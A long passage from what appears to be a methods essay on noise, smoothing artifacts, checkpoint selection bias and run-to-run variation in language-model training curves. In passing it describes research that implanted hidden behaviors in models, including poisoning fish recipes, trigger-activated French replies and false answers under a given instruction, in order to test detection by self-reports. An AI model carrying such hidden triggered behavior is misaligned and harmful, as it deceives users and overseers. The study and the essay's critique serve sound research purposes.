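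A rise that passes this test shows only that the model behaved differently late in that run. If the first hundred updates favored code by chance, every later rollout would reflect that, however large the batch.

### Testing the same model again

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured noise directly by testing finished models repeatedly with different evaluation seeds. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, they ran nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters 20 times each on AIME 2024, AMC 2023 (40 problems) and MATH500 (500 problems). Scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME and 13 on AMC. They advise averaging at least 10 runs.

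The paper's text gives a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points, but sampling noise alone can't produce the upper figure. On 30 problems with independent answers, the standard deviation is at most 9.1 points, and it reaches that only if the model has an even chance on every problem. The 15 points are more likely the distance between the best and worst of 20 runs, which would correspond to a standard deviation of about 4. This is still large enough to matter. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested several models trained with reinforcement learning, and the models' gains on AIME 2024 fell within the original 1.5-billion-parameter model's range across seeds.

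A single 30-problem test can have a standard deviation of 4 points between evaluation seeds and a standard error of 9 points. Changing the seed varies the answers but not the problems, so the spread between seeds captures only part of the uncertainty about how the model would do on other problems. Averaging 64 runs on AIME gives a very precise score on its 30 problems but does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from having so few problems.

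In *Evaluation is All You Need*, Sun, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested how stable such averages are. They repeated 12 evaluations, covering four models and three benchmarks, with identical settings and 64 answers per question. The two scores differed by 0 to 1.4 points. They also found that, with some software, reusing one fixed seed for every repetition can make the model produce the same answer each time. For their smallest model, the score stopped changing after the first answer in 37 of 48 such tests. A paper may therefore report an average over 16 answers that is as noisy as a single answer. In these tests, scores varied far more between seeds than between repeated evaluations with fresh seeds.

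Tests of tool calling show a similar range. Liu and colleagues ran five models with 10 evaluation seeds each on BFCL, a benchmark that checks whether models call the right functions with the right arguments. Scores hardly moved on single-turn tasks but deviated by up to about 3% on multi-turn tasks. Liu and colleagues attribute the multi-turn deviations to small early differences that change the rest of the conversation. A behavior curve for a model that makes many calls in a row is likely to be noisier for the same reason.

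Other settings moved the scores more than the seed did. For one model with 4 billion parameters, adding a few instructions to the system prompt raised the multi-turn score from 22.7% to 37.2%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 39.4%. Changing the format of earlier turns in the model's input changed scores by 6 to 8 points for three models. Hardware can matter too. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested the same models on five computing clusters and saw AIME 2024 scores differ by up to 8 points. If the prompt, software or machine changes halfway through testing, the behavior curve could therefore show a step unrelated to training, and an error bar based on rollouts would not cover it.

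If a language model does the counting, it adds noise. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images and tools, uses a language model to judge whether an agent succeeded. Repeating the whole procedure three times for two agents gave standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.70 points. Judging one fixed set of rollouts three times gave standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79 points for the same two underlying models. The paper concludes that both sources of noise are small. Three repetitions estimate a standard deviation very roughly, but in these results the judge alone varied about as much as the whole procedure. Judge noise matters for behaviors such as correcting one's own mistakes, which a program can't detect as easily as a tool call.

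Error bars from evaluation seeds are easy to misread as evidence about training. Liu and colleagues trained one model on single-turn examples and another on multi-turn examples, and compared both with the original model on multi-turn tasks. The original scored 22.7 ± 0.9, the single-turn model 20.2 ± 0.6, and the multi-turn model 15.9 ± 0.4. They note that each training result comes from a single run and that the benchmark scores are averages over three evaluation seeds, so the ± figures can't include the spread between training runs. The multi-turn model is clearly worse than the original, but one run can't establish that multi-turn training data usually has this effect.

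### Moving averages and exponential averages

Raw curves are often too jagged to read, so researchers smooth them. A trailing moving average uses only the current measurement and earlier ones. If the noise is independent across measurements, averaging k of them divides the standard error by √k, so a window of 16 measurements cuts a standard error of 3.2 points to 0.8.

Smoothing also delays the curve. The 16 points in the window are on average 7.5 steps old, so a steadily rising curve appears 7.5 steps late. Suppose the share of rollouts with a tool call jumps from 10% to 70% at step 100. The smoothed curve shows 13.75% at step 100, 40% at step 107 and 70% only at step 115, which turns the jump into a straight ramp of 16 steps. A centered window, which also includes later points, removes the average delay but makes the ramp begin before the jump.

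Smoothing also flattens short events. If code use rises from 40% to 80% for five steps and then falls back, a 16-step average peaks at 52.5%.

The exponential average works differently. It keeps a running value and updates it at each point:

new value = a × previous value + (1 − a) × new point

The exponential average has a weight a between 0 and 1, and a larger a smooths more. After many points, the average multiplies independent noise by √((1 − a)/(1 + a)) and delays a steady trend by a/(1 − a) points. With a weight of 0.9, noise falls by a factor of 4.4 and the delay is 9 points.

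| Smoothing | Noise divided by | Average delay | Points until 90% of a jump is visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trailing average of 16 points | 4.0 | 7.5 points | 15 |
| Exponential, weight 0.6 | 2.0 | 1.5 points | 5 |
| Exponential, weight 0.9 | 4.4 | 9 points | 22 |
| Exponential, weight 0.99 | 14.1 | 99 points | 230 |

The delays are measured in logged points, which may be more than one training step apart. If a training program logs every 10 steps, as Hugging Face's GRPO trainer does by default, a weight of 0.9 delays the curve by 90 steps. That is almost as long as code use took to double in *ToRL*. TensorBoard, a widely used viewer for training logs, has long used a default weight of 0.6 and drawn the raw line faintly behind the smoothed one. This is mild smoothing, but a reader can't tell from a screenshot whether someone changed the weight.

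An exponential average also depends on its starting value. In the simplest version, the first running value is the first raw point, which still has a weight of 39% in the tenth value when a is 0.9. If the first batch contains unusually few tool calls, the curve starts too low and climbs toward the true rate over the next 20 or 30 points, so a model that has not changed appears to be learning to use tools. Some software corrects for this by rescaling the early weights.

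### Trends that come from smoothing

Smoothing noise can produce waves that look like meaningful changes. *The Summation of Random Causes as the Source of Cyclic Processes* (Slutzky, 1937; first published in Russian in 1927) gives the classic demonstration. Slutzky took the last digits of numbers drawn in a government lottery and added each digit to its neighbors in a moving sum of ten, which has the same shape as a moving average. The digits had no pattern, but their sums rose and fell in long waves. He plotted a short section of the sums beside an index of English business cycles from 1855 to 1877, and the two lines look very similar. Part of the match may come from his choice of section, but the waves run through the whole series.

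The waves arise because neighboring sums share most of their digits. Two consecutive sums of ten digits have nine in common, so an unusually high digit raises ten sums in a row. In general, with a window of n points, values t places apart have a correlation of (n − t)/n, which falls to zero once the windows no longer overlap. Statisticians call this the Slutsky-Yule effect, after Slutsky and the British mathematician George Udny Yule, who found it independently (Mahon and Davies, 2009, *The Meaning of Slutsky*).

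The same thing happens to a flat behavior curve. If the rate is constant at 40%, ρ is 0.5, and each batch has 8 prompts with 8 rollouts each, as for the smaller *CODESCOUT* model, each raw point has a standard error of 13 percentage points. A 16-step average reduces this to 3.2. A plot of 100 steps contains only about six windows that don't overlap, and the highest of six such averages is typically about 8 points above the lowest. The smoothed line would therefore wander gradually by 8 points or more, without visible scatter. If the vertical axis covers only that range, the reader may see a dip and recovery or a steady climb. A raw plot of the same data would show points scattered between roughly 15% and 65%, and few people would see a trend.

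Smoothing twice strengthens the effect. Slutsky took moving sums of his moving sums and got an even smoother curve. A training curve is smoothed twice if the program logs an average over several steps and the plotting tool then smooths the log.

Smoothing also makes statistical tests unreliable if they assume independent data. Suppose a researcher uses such a test to compare the first 50 smoothed points of a curve with the last 50. After a 16-step average, consecutive points have a correlation of 0.94, so 50 of them contain about as much information as three or four independent ones. The test underestimates the standard error by a factor of nearly 4. With a 5% threshold, the researcher would find a significant difference in more than half of all curves where the underlying rate never changed. Testing the correlation between smoothed tool use and the step number has the same problem. Researchers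 can avoid it by testing the raw points, or by averaging non-overlapping blocks of steps and treating each block as one observation.

If researchers smooth a curve before calculating the scatter of its points, the shaded band shows only the noise left after smoothing. With a 16-step window, the band could be a quarter as wide as the scatter of the raw points.

### When smoothing is harmless

Smoothing does little damage if a paper states the method and the window, shows the raw points behind the line, as *CUA-Gym* does, and claims only a change that is slow compared with the window. Even an unstated window may have little effect on the size of a gradual rise. Code use in *ToRL* rose by 40 points in 100 steps, or 0.4 points per step on average. If Li and colleagues applied their 16-step window to that plot too, the smoothed line would run about 3 points below the true rate during a steady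 climb, which hardly affects the claim that code use doubled. The same window would matter a great deal for a claim that a behavior appeared suddenly or began at a certain step, because it turns a one-step jump into a 16-step ramp. Readers need the raw points to judge such a claim.

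## Chosen checkpoints and short training runs

Readers usually see only some of the points from a training run. Researchers may report one checkpoint out of many, compare two steps out of hundreds, or end a plot at a step they picked after seeing the results. When the choice depends on the measurements, it favors points that were high or low by chance, so the noise no longer averages out.

### The best of several noisy readings

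Suppose a model has stopped changing and a researcher tests ten of its checkpoints, each on a different set of prompts. The average of the ten measured rates is a fair estimate of the true rate, but the highest tends to be too high because picking the highest favors rates with upward errors. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of the ten is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true rate.

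| Readings to choose from | Expected excess of the highest | If the standard error is 3.2 points | If it is 13 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 standard errors | 3.7 points | 15 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.9 | 20 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 6.0 | 24 |

The two right-hand columns use the standard errors for one training batch in *ToRL* and one for the smaller *CODESCOUT* model, at a rate of 40% and ρ = 0.5. The excess grows slowly with the number of readings: going from 10 to 20 readings adds only a third of a standard error. Testing each checkpoint on four times as many prompts halves the excess.

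Readings from neighboring checkpoints are seldom independent. On a fixed test set, every checkpoint answers the same questions, so an easy set raises all the readings together without favoring any checkpoint. Under greedy decoding, checkpoints a few steps apart may also give many identical answers. If every pair of readings has a correlation of r, the expected excess of the highest reading over the true rate is √(1 − r) times what it would be for independent readings. With r at 0.5, the highest of ten readings lies on average 1.09 standard errors above the true rate.

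Real checkpoints do differ, so the best reading is partly the best for a good reason. If the true scores of the checkpoints have a standard deviation of τ and each reading adds noise with a standard deviation of σ, the real share of the winner's lead is

τ² / (τ² + σ²)

If the checkpoints' true scores have a standard deviation (τ) of 1 point and the measurement noise has a standard deviation (σ) of 3 points, the highest of ten readings will exceed the average checkpoint's score by about 4.9 points on average. If that checkpoint were tested again, its expected lead would be about half a point.

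### Choosing where a behavior shows most

A researcher can choose both the start and the end of a reported rise. If the underlying curve is flat, the highest of the last five values is on average 2.33 standard errors above the lowest of the first five. With the batches in *ToRL*, that would look like a rise of about 7 points, and with those of the smaller *CODESCOUT* model, about 30 points.

Choosing which steps to plot has a similar effect, even with some averaging. For the same *CODESCOUT* model, an average over ten steps has a standard error of about 4 points. A 100-step curve with no underlying trend contains nine pairs of adjacent ten-step blocks, and the pair with the largest rise shows a gain of nearly 9 points on average. A plot of only those 20 steps would seem to show the model learning.

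Example traces leave the most room for choice. The recipe in *ToRL* produces about 205,000 rollouts in 100 steps. A behavior that appears at a constant rate of once in 10,000 rollouts would still supply about 20 examples. Presenting the clearest one, from the step where the behavior is most visible, can make the behavior look common.

Choosing a checkpoint for its accuracy can also inflate the measured rate of a behavior that played no part in the choice. If rollouts that use code are more accurate, a test that by chance contains more of them will also tend to score higher. When researchers measure accuracy and code use on the same rollouts, the expected excess in code use is the figure from the table multiplied by the correlation between the errors in the two measurements. With a correlation of 0.5 and a standard error of 3.2 points, measured code use at the best of 20 checkpoints would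 be about 3 points too high on average. Measuring code use on new rollouts from the chosen checkpoint removes this excess.

Some researchers deliberately pick the checkpoint where a behavior is strongest. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) gave models hidden behaviors through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate written answers. They then trained a small add-on for each model that makes it describe its own behavior. One model learned to slip poisonous ingredients into fish recipes and began giving other harmful advice, mostly in conversations about the sea. For this behavior and two others, the researchers tested the saved checkpoints and kept the one where the behavior was strongest.

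For the fish recipes, the chosen checkpoint was step 690 of 750, where a language model judged 8.8% of answers in sea-related contexts to be misaligned, against 2.9% in other contexts. This choice suits their purpose, because testing self-reports requires a model that has a behavior to report. But they used this same 5.9-point gap to choose the checkpoint, so a fresh measurement would probably give a smaller one. The gap also measures the behavior at its peak, which gives little information about its strength over the rest of the run.

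### What selection gained when researchers checked

Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured how much of a chosen checkpoint's lead remains on new questions, using 75 finished supervised fine-tuning runs with 10 to 31 saved checkpoints each. The median gap between a run's best and worst checkpoints was 3.5 points, but on the full test set the best checkpoint beat the last one by only 0.97 points on average.

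They then split the test questions into random halves, 200 times per run, and each time chose the most accurate checkpoint on one half and scored it on both. The chosen checkpoint beat the last one by 1.33 points on the half used for choosing and by 0.05 points on the other half, with a 95% interval from −0.22 to +0.34. The growth in the apparent lead is also consistent with noise. Halving the number of questions makes sampling noise about 1.41 times as large, and the lead grew by a factor of 1.37, from 0.97 to 1.33 points.

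Choosing checkpoints on separate validation data gave a similar result. In 60 runs on mathematics, Chang and colleagues picked the checkpoint with the most correct answers on 305 to 313 validation examples, then tested it on independent questions. On average, it scored 0.01 points higher than the last checkpoint, with an interval from −0.33 to +0.35. The average gain was positive in 9 of the 19 configurations and negative in 10. Checkpoints chosen with only 32 validation examples scored 0.31 points lower than the last checkpoint, though that interval also included zero. Those chosen by validation loss, which measures how improbable the reference answers are under the model, scored 0.70 points lower, with an interval that excluded zero.

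Chang and colleagues repeated the comparison on 12 new training runs on commonsense questions. They fixed the plan before training and used 1,024 validation questions. The chosen checkpoints gained 0.09 points over the last ones, again with an interval that included zero. Chang and colleagues treat such results as inconclusive and don't claim that the chosen and last checkpoints are equally good. The intervals do make an average gain of half a point or more unlikely in the two main comparisons.

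Checkpoint selection may bring larger gains in reinforcement learning, because a model that learns from its own rollouts can get worse late in training. In early experiments by Sutawika and colleagues, for example, the largest model's reward collapsed. If a run ends in such a collapse, almost any earlier checkpoint is better than the last one.

*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) studies a reinforcement learning method that splits an answer partway through and continues it in several ways, so that the results show how much the step after the split mattered. The paper compares four rules for placing the split, two based on existing practice and two of its own. The researchers trained three models on mathematics and on programming with each rule, which gives 24 combinations. They tested the models every 20 training steps and reported each run at the checkpoint with the best average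 score.

In an appendix they recomputed all 24 results in two other ways. One used the best checkpoint for each benchmark separately, so a single row of results could mix three versions of a model. The other used the checkpoint at the same fixed step for all runs in a group. Separate best checkpoints scored higher than the fixed step by 1.98 points for the existing rules and by 1.71 points for the authors' own. They also scored 0.52 points higher on average than the selection rule used in the main results, so that rule added about 1.3 points over a fixed step.

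Sampling noise alone could produce a gain of 1.3 points. One of the models, OLMo-3-7B, answered 674 mathematics questions from one benchmark and 500 from another once each, and 30 competition problems 16 times each. At a ρ of 0.5, sampling noise gives the average of the three scores a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the best of 20 equally good checkpoints would be expected to score about 1.3 points above their average. The close match with the observed gain is partly a coincidence, because early checkpoints are usually weaker, which leaves fewer than 20 with a real chance of scoring best, and because the observed gain also covers the programming runs. Still, a gain this small is no evidence that the chosen checkpoints were truly better.

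Checkpoint selection raised the scores of the existing rules slightly more than those of the new ones, so it can't explain the new rules' lead. One of the new rules led in mathematics on all three models under every selection method. Where scores were closer, the ranking changed with the method. In programming with Qwen3-4B, where the four rules were within 0.8 points of each other, one of the existing rules took the lead at the fixed step. In mathematics with OLMo-3-7B, the best new rule scored 23.3% at its best checkpoint but 21.2% at the fixed step, where it was level with the other new rule.

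The bias largely cancels when researchers test and select all methods in the same way. It doesn't cancel in a comparison with the untrained model, which has only one test score, or with another paper that tested fewer checkpoints. Retesting the chosen checkpoint would show how much of its score was luck, but this requires a saved model. For the mathematics runs on two of the three models, *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* saved no checkpoints and took the scores from the test log.

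### Choosing a checkpoint fairly

Selecting a checkpoint for release often makes sense, because the last one may not be the best. The released model's score describes one set of weights, and a fresh test can support it. A claim that a behavior rises during training covers every checkpoint, including those nobody would release, so evidence about the best one can't establish it.

For the first kind of claim, fixing the selection rule in advance and using a separate set of questions solve most of the problem. *PRAGREST* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a rule in detail. The researchers used GRPO to train models to understand what speakers imply without saying it, and saved a checkpoint at every step, for fewer than 100 per run. To choose a checkpoint, they had the model generate new questions, sampled 100 from each of six categories, and removed any that also appeared in the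 training data. They tested every checkpoint on the same questions and chose the one with the highest accuracy, taking the later step in an exact tie.

The selection questions are separate from the four benchmarks used to report results. With 600 questions and an accuracy of, say, 80%, one score has a standard error of 1.6 points. If 90 such scores were independent, the highest would be about 4 points too high. The actual excess is smaller because all checkpoints answered the same questions, and it doesn't carry over to the benchmark scores. Scores on 600 questions move in steps of 0.17 points, so several checkpoints could easily tie. The rule for ties prevents a researcher from then picking the one that did best on the benchmarks.

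A weakness of the rule is that Park and colleagues scored the selection questions with the same language model judge that supplied the reward in training. In a check on 100 examples, this judge agreed with human reviewers 80% of the time. If training had taught the model to give answers that the judge wrongly rates highly, the rule would favor the checkpoints that did this most.

Kutsyk and Zieliński saved their add-on every 25 steps up to step 200, which gave eight checkpoints per behavior. They had no separate prompts for choosing among the checkpoints, so they split their 100 test prompts into random halves 200 times, each time choosing the checkpoint that did best on one half and measuring it on the other. For six of seven behaviors, the step chosen most often was the same as the one in their main results.

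They then reported that checkpoint's score on all 100 prompts, and the held-out scores came within 0.3 points of it. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because when the same checkpoint wins nearly every split, its average over many random halves has to be close to its score on the full set. The final choice also used all 100 prompts, which left none held out. The possible overstatement is small, however. Across their eight test cases, the add-on reported the right behavior for 66% of prompts on average, against 39% for an earlier method. At a rate of 66% on 100 prompts, picking the best of eight equally good checkpoints would overstate the rate by at most about 7 points, far less than the 27-point lead.

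For the seventh behavior, learned from fish recipes, the procedure selected step 125 in 156 of the 200 splits, but Kutsyk and Zieliński kept step 25 because its self-reports described the behavior in more general terms. They disclose this and show that the add-on from step 125 would have scored within a point of the one they reported. That score measures how often the add-on names the right behavior. But they also claim that the add-on's reports describe general tendencies more often than the earlier method's do, and they chose this checkpoint partly for that quality. Counting general reports at step 125 would have shown how much the choice contributed.

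### Where the curve ends

The step at which a run ends is also a choice, and it can change the conclusion as much as the choice of checkpoint. Under the formula from Hu and colleagues, a steady accuracy gap produces an S-shaped curve. If the share of rollouts with a tool call starts at 1% and reaches 50% at step 200, it would be 9% at step 100, 91% at step 300 and 99% at step 400. With the same recipe and the same random choices, a research group that stopped at step 100 could report that tool use stayed rare, and one that stopped at step 400 could report that it became nearly universal.

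Whether a behavior rises or falls over a run can also depend on when the run ends. In the formula, the accuracy gap determines the growth rate of the odds of a tool call, which are the share of rollouts with a call divided by the share without. Suppose rollouts with calls are less accurate at first, catch up at step 100, and keep improving relative to the others at the same steady pace. The share of rollouts with calls then falls until step 100 and returns to its starting level at step 200. A run that ends before step 200 shows a net fall, and one that ends later shows a net rise. The dip and recovery in *Agent RL Scaling Law* have this general shape.

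A flat stretch near zero is especially hard to interpret because the share changes slowly there. At a share of 5.4%, where one model in *PRIOR* ended, a given accuracy gap would change the share about five times more slowly than at 50%. A curve this low can look settled while it is slowly recovering. A behavior that had not appeared when training stopped may also have needed more time, and statisticians call such an onset censored.

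Some published curves settle late. In the chart-reading model of Su and colleagues, the number of calls per answer fell and then leveled off after 250 to 300 of 500 steps, so a 150-step run would probably have ended during the fall. Kutsyk and Zieliński tracked a model as it learned, through supervised fine-tuning, to answer in French whenever a hidden marker appeared in the prompt. Their measure compares how French the answers are with and without the marker, and a value near 1 means the model has fully learned the behavior. It was 0.00 at step 10, 0.26 at step 100, at least 0.70 from step 120 and 0.96 at step 160. Ending the run at step 100 would have made the effect of the training data look weak.

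The same authors taught two models to give false answers under a particular instruction. For Qwen3-14B, the effect was strongest at step 750, the last step of training, so it may still have been growing. For Gemma-4-12B, it was strongest at step 150 among the checkpoints they examined from steps 50 to 450. Because the effect peaked at different steps, comparing the two models at step 150 could give a different answer from comparing them at step 450.

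*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* plots only the first 280 steps of its OLMo-3-7B runs on mathematics. The paper's own two rules reached their best scores within that window, at steps 260 and 280, while the two existing rules reached theirs later, at steps 320 and 440. The plot alone therefore makes the existing rules look weaker than they eventually became, though the caption gives the window and warns that the results table can include later checkpoints.

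The size of a lead can also depend on the horizon, as it did in the programming results for the same model. With the first 520 steps counted, the best rule scored 34.9% and the runner-up 31.5%, a lead of 3.4 points. With only the first 440 counted, the scores were 33.1% and 31.5%, a lead of 1.6 points. The best rule reached its top score at step 520, the last step counted, so a longer horizon might have widened the lead further.

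Short training runs disadvantage slower algorithms the most, such as PPO in *Agent RL Scaling Law*. A comparison at a fixed step only shows which method is ahead at that step, so researchers would have to train both until they level off to find out which ends higher.

### Guarding against a misleading end point

Researchers can fix the number of steps before training starts. If they instead stop when the curve looks right, noise again affects where the run ends. For example, if a model calls a tool in a steady 40% of rollouts and the standard error is 13 points at each step, a rule to stop at the first reading above 60% would end the run within 20 steps about 70% of the time. The curve would then end with a large rise, even though the underlying rate had not changed.

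Stopping when scores level off is a milder version of the same practice. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* trained most groups of runs until the average score stopped improving appreciably. Its runs with OLMo-3-7B on mathematics lasted between 340 and 460 steps. This saves computation, and the existing rules got more steps on average than the paper's own (430 against 380), which if anything favored the existing rules. But a few scores in a row that are low by chance can look like a plateau, especially when tests are 20 steps apart. The paper's Qwen3-4B runs all lasted exactly 680 steps, which avoids the problem.

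The plot should show the curve from the untrained model to the last step trained, with the raw points and a mark at any chosen checkpoint. The same paper's plots for Qwen3-4B omit the warm-up and begin at step 100. That does little harm when comparing accuracy between methods, but on a behavior curve it would hide the starting level and therefore the size of the rise. The steps after the best checkpoint are also needed, because they show whether the behavior lasted.

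It also helps to train at least one run for two or three times the planned length. In the dip example, a run shows a net rise only after twice the time it takes to reach the lowest point. At the speed Li and colleagues measured, extending a run from 100 to 300 steps would take about 13 more hours on the same machine. A single long run can reveal a reversal or a late rise, but not how often other seeds would do the same.

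Continuing from the last checkpoint takes less compute than starting again, but it only works if the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, stayed constant. Many recipes lower it toward the end of training. Park and colleagues, for example, used a cosine schedule, which lowers it gradually after a short warm-up. A behavior curve from such a run may flatten because the updates have become tiny, even if larger updates would have kept changing the behavior. Testing this requires a new run from the beginning, with the schedule stretched over the longer training period.

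## Why two runs of the same recipe diverge

Two runs that differ only in their training seed usually start from the same pretrained weights, unlike networks trained from scratch, whose random initial weights also depend on the seed. The two models are therefore identical at step 0, but they can end far apart. Three GRPO runs in *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) had a standard deviation of 12 points on one measure, and in *Why2Speak* (2026) one effect was positive for two seeds and negative for a third. The seed accounts for only part of the randomness behind such differences.

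### What the seed controls

In *WinDOM*, Li Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 2-billion-parameter model to click on the right part of a screenshot, and repeated their best recipe with three seeds. All three runs loaded the same starting file. The seed determined which 8,000 prompts the run used, their order, and the sampling of the rollouts. The prompts came from a training set of 45,095, so two runs would share about 1,400 of their 8,000 prompts.

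The seed can affect how much a model learns from its first batch, because a prompt has no effect on the update if all of its rollouts earn the same reward. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports two runs of a small model on school mathematics problems. At the start, 72% of the batch contributed to the update with one seed and 44% with the other.

Many researchers save memory by training only an adapter, a set of small matrices added to the model's frozen weights. In LoRA, a common method, these matrices come in pairs, and one matrix in each pair starts with random values. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the seed sets these values and the order of the data. The other matrix normally starts at zero, so the adapter doesn't change the model's answers before training, but the random values influence the direction of the first updates.

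"Three seeds" doesn't mean the same thing in every paper. Li Chen and colleagues changed the prompts, while Hu and colleagues used the same questions in the same order in all their reinforcement learning runs. If the choice of prompts causes part of the spread between runs, a study that holds the prompts fixed will underestimate how much the result would vary with new prompts.

### What varies when the seed is fixed

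Repeating a run with the same seed usually doesn't reproduce its curve exactly. In *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training*, part of the documentation for the open-source training library verl, Hu, Huang and colleagues warn that, by default, two runs with identical settings can produce different reward curves. They attribute this to the arithmetic on graphics processors (GPUs), the scheduling of requests, and how the software groups and distributes them.

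Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives the example of adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰, which gives 0 because rounding loses the 0.1. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server generating text processes several requests together, and the number of requests affects how it splits up its sums. That number depends on how busy the server is, so the same prompt can get slightly different token probabilities at different times.

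When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny change in probability can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the rollout can then differ too. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports tests with an 8-billion-parameter model on SGLang, a program for running language models. Under ordinary settings, 50 trials of the same prompt in changing batches gave between 1 and 18 different outputs, depending on the prompt and the software. In deterministic mode, every test gave only one distinct output.

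The number of GPUs that share a model can also change its output, according to *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025). Many reinforcement learning systems use one program to generate rollouts and another to update the weights, and the two can assign different probabilities to the same text. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* cites evidence that reinforcement learning amplifies these small mismatches and becomes less stable. Other kinds of training are also sensitive to small differences. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites work by Summers and Dinneen in which changing a single bit of the initial weights led to very different final models.

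Researchers can remove much of this variation, but this slows training. LMSYS and the developers of the training library slime obtained identical curves from two GRPO runs. They had to fix the order of operations in both text generation and weight updates, and generating text took about 34% longer on average. A similar mode in verl typically reduces training throughput by 10% to 30%, or more if a second model supplies the reward.

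The verl mode doesn't work for rollouts in which the model calls tools over several turns. Tool calls take varying amounts of time, so the model's follow-up requests reach the server in a different order in each run. According to the verl documentation, this is inherent to such training. Runs are therefore hardest to repeat exactly for the models whose tool use researchers most want to track.

Tools can also return different results. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, trained a model to write research reports using live web search, web browsing and a search engine for scientific papers. A website may change or fail to load between runs, though they did not measure how often this happened. During training, a language model also writes new grading criteria based on the strengths and weaknesses of the current rollouts, so two runs that produce different reports will come to grade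 reports differently.

A fully deterministic system would reproduce the same curve every time, including any lucky start, so rerunning it would not show whether a rise is typical. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) makes a similar distinction between the seed, which controls the random choice of tokens, and deterministic arithmetic and serving, which make the computation repeatable.

### How a small difference feeds back into training

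In supervised fine-tuning, researchers choose the training examples in advance, and a new seed mostly changes their order. In reinforcement learning, a run that happens to produce more successful tool calls in its first few batches will produce more tool calls in the next ones, so it will then train on different rollouts than a less lucky run.

It is tempting to conclude that small differences must grow, but the formula from Hu and colleagues doesn't predict this. In their model, every possible rollout for a question has a probability p, which changes at the rate

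p × (reward − average reward)

Correct rollouts have a reward of 1 and incorrect ones a reward of 0. It follows that C, the accuracy of rollouts that call a tool, grows at the rate C × (1 − C). The same reasoning gives D × (1 − D) for the accuracy D of rollouts without a call. If C starts at C₀, its value at time t is

C(t) = C₀eᵗ / (C₀eᵗ + 1 − C₀)

and D(t) has the same form with D₀. The unit of time depends on the size of the updates.

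As before, I is the share of rollouts with a tool call, and the logarithm of its odds, I / (1 − I), grows at the rate C − D. Adding up C over time gives ln(C₀eᵗ + 1 − C₀), and D gives the matching expression, so

odds(t) = odds(0) × (C₀eᵗ + 1 − C₀) / (D₀eᵗ + 1 − D₀)

As training continues, the fraction approaches C₀ / D₀. Suppose half of the rollouts call a tool, and 60% of those are correct, compared with 50% of the rest. The odds of a tool call start at 1 and approach 1.2, so the share of rollouts with a call rises from 50% to only 54.5%. If the two accuracies are swapped, the share falls to 45.5%.

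Counting rollouts shows why the change is so small. Of 100 initial rollouts, 30 call a tool and are correct, and 25 are correct without one. In the model, the incorrect rollouts gradually disappear while the correct ones keep their proportions, which leaves tool calls in 30 out of 55 rollouts, or 54.5%.

The S-shaped curves described earlier depend on a steady accuracy gap, but here the gap closes as both accuracies approach 100%. For code use to rise from 40% to 80%, as in *ToRL*, the odds of using code would have to grow sixfold. Answers with code would need to start at least six times as accurate as answers without it, for example 60% against 10%. A ratio that high can occur on a few hard problems but is unlikely across a whole training set.

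The formula also doesn't make early differences grow, because the factor that multiplies the odds doesn't depend on I. If one run starts with calls in 40% of rollouts and another in 45%, and both have the accuracies from the first example, they end at 44.4% and 49.5%, so the gap stays at about 5 points.

Under the formula, tool use on a single question cannot fall and then recover, because whichever group of rollouts is more accurate at the start stays more accurate. The average over many questions can still fall and recover if tool use falls quickly on some questions and rises slowly on others. The dip and recovery in *Agent RL Scaling Law* could come from such an average, or the model may have become better at writing code, which the formula leaves out.

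### Where larger changes could come from

A real language model uses the same weights for every question, so an update on one problem changes its behavior on others. If code helps with a few arithmetic problems, the model may start writing code for algebra problems that it could already solve without code. Training could also improve the code itself, which would raise C on problems the model has not yet seen.

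These effects could form a loop in which more tool calls give the model more practice, practice makes the calls more successful, and success leads to more calls. Suppose tool calls help only once the model makes them in more than 40% of rollouts. A run that reached 42% by chance would then keep rising, while one that slipped to 38% would keep falling, and the two could end at opposite extremes. This loop is a hypothesis that none of the studies discussed here, including Hu and colleagues', tests.

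Researchers could test whether the loop exists by starting several runs from one checkpoint and, in some of them, discarding a random part of the tool-using rollouts for the first few steps. If it does, the difference in tool use between the two groups of runs should keep growing after they stop discarding rollouts. If the simple formula is more accurate, the ratio of the two groups' odds of using tools should stay about the same.

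Li Chen and colleagues suggest how a run could get stuck. After long supervised training, their model gave nearly the same answer in every rollout for a prompt, so the rewards were almost equal and GRPO had little to learn from. Doubling the length of one such run didn't improve its accuracy on unfamiliar screenshots. In their logs, models with long supervised training had more prompts on which all rewards were equal. This fits the explanation, but they acknowledge that they haven't ruled out others. If it is right, further training could also do little to change a run that happened to settle early into always or never calling a tool.

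### How much one batch shows about the accuracy gap

In the formula, tool use follows the true accuracy gap, but a real update depends on the gap measured in its batch of rollouts, which by chance can be larger, smaller or even reversed.

If 40% of the 2,048 rollouts in a *ToRL* batch use code, the batch compares about 819 rollouts with code and 1,229 without. With both accuracies near 50% and independent rollouts, the standard error of the measured gap is

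√(0.25 / 819 + 0.25 / 1,229)

which is about 2.3 points. If code truly helps by 2 points, about one batch in five will make it look harmful.

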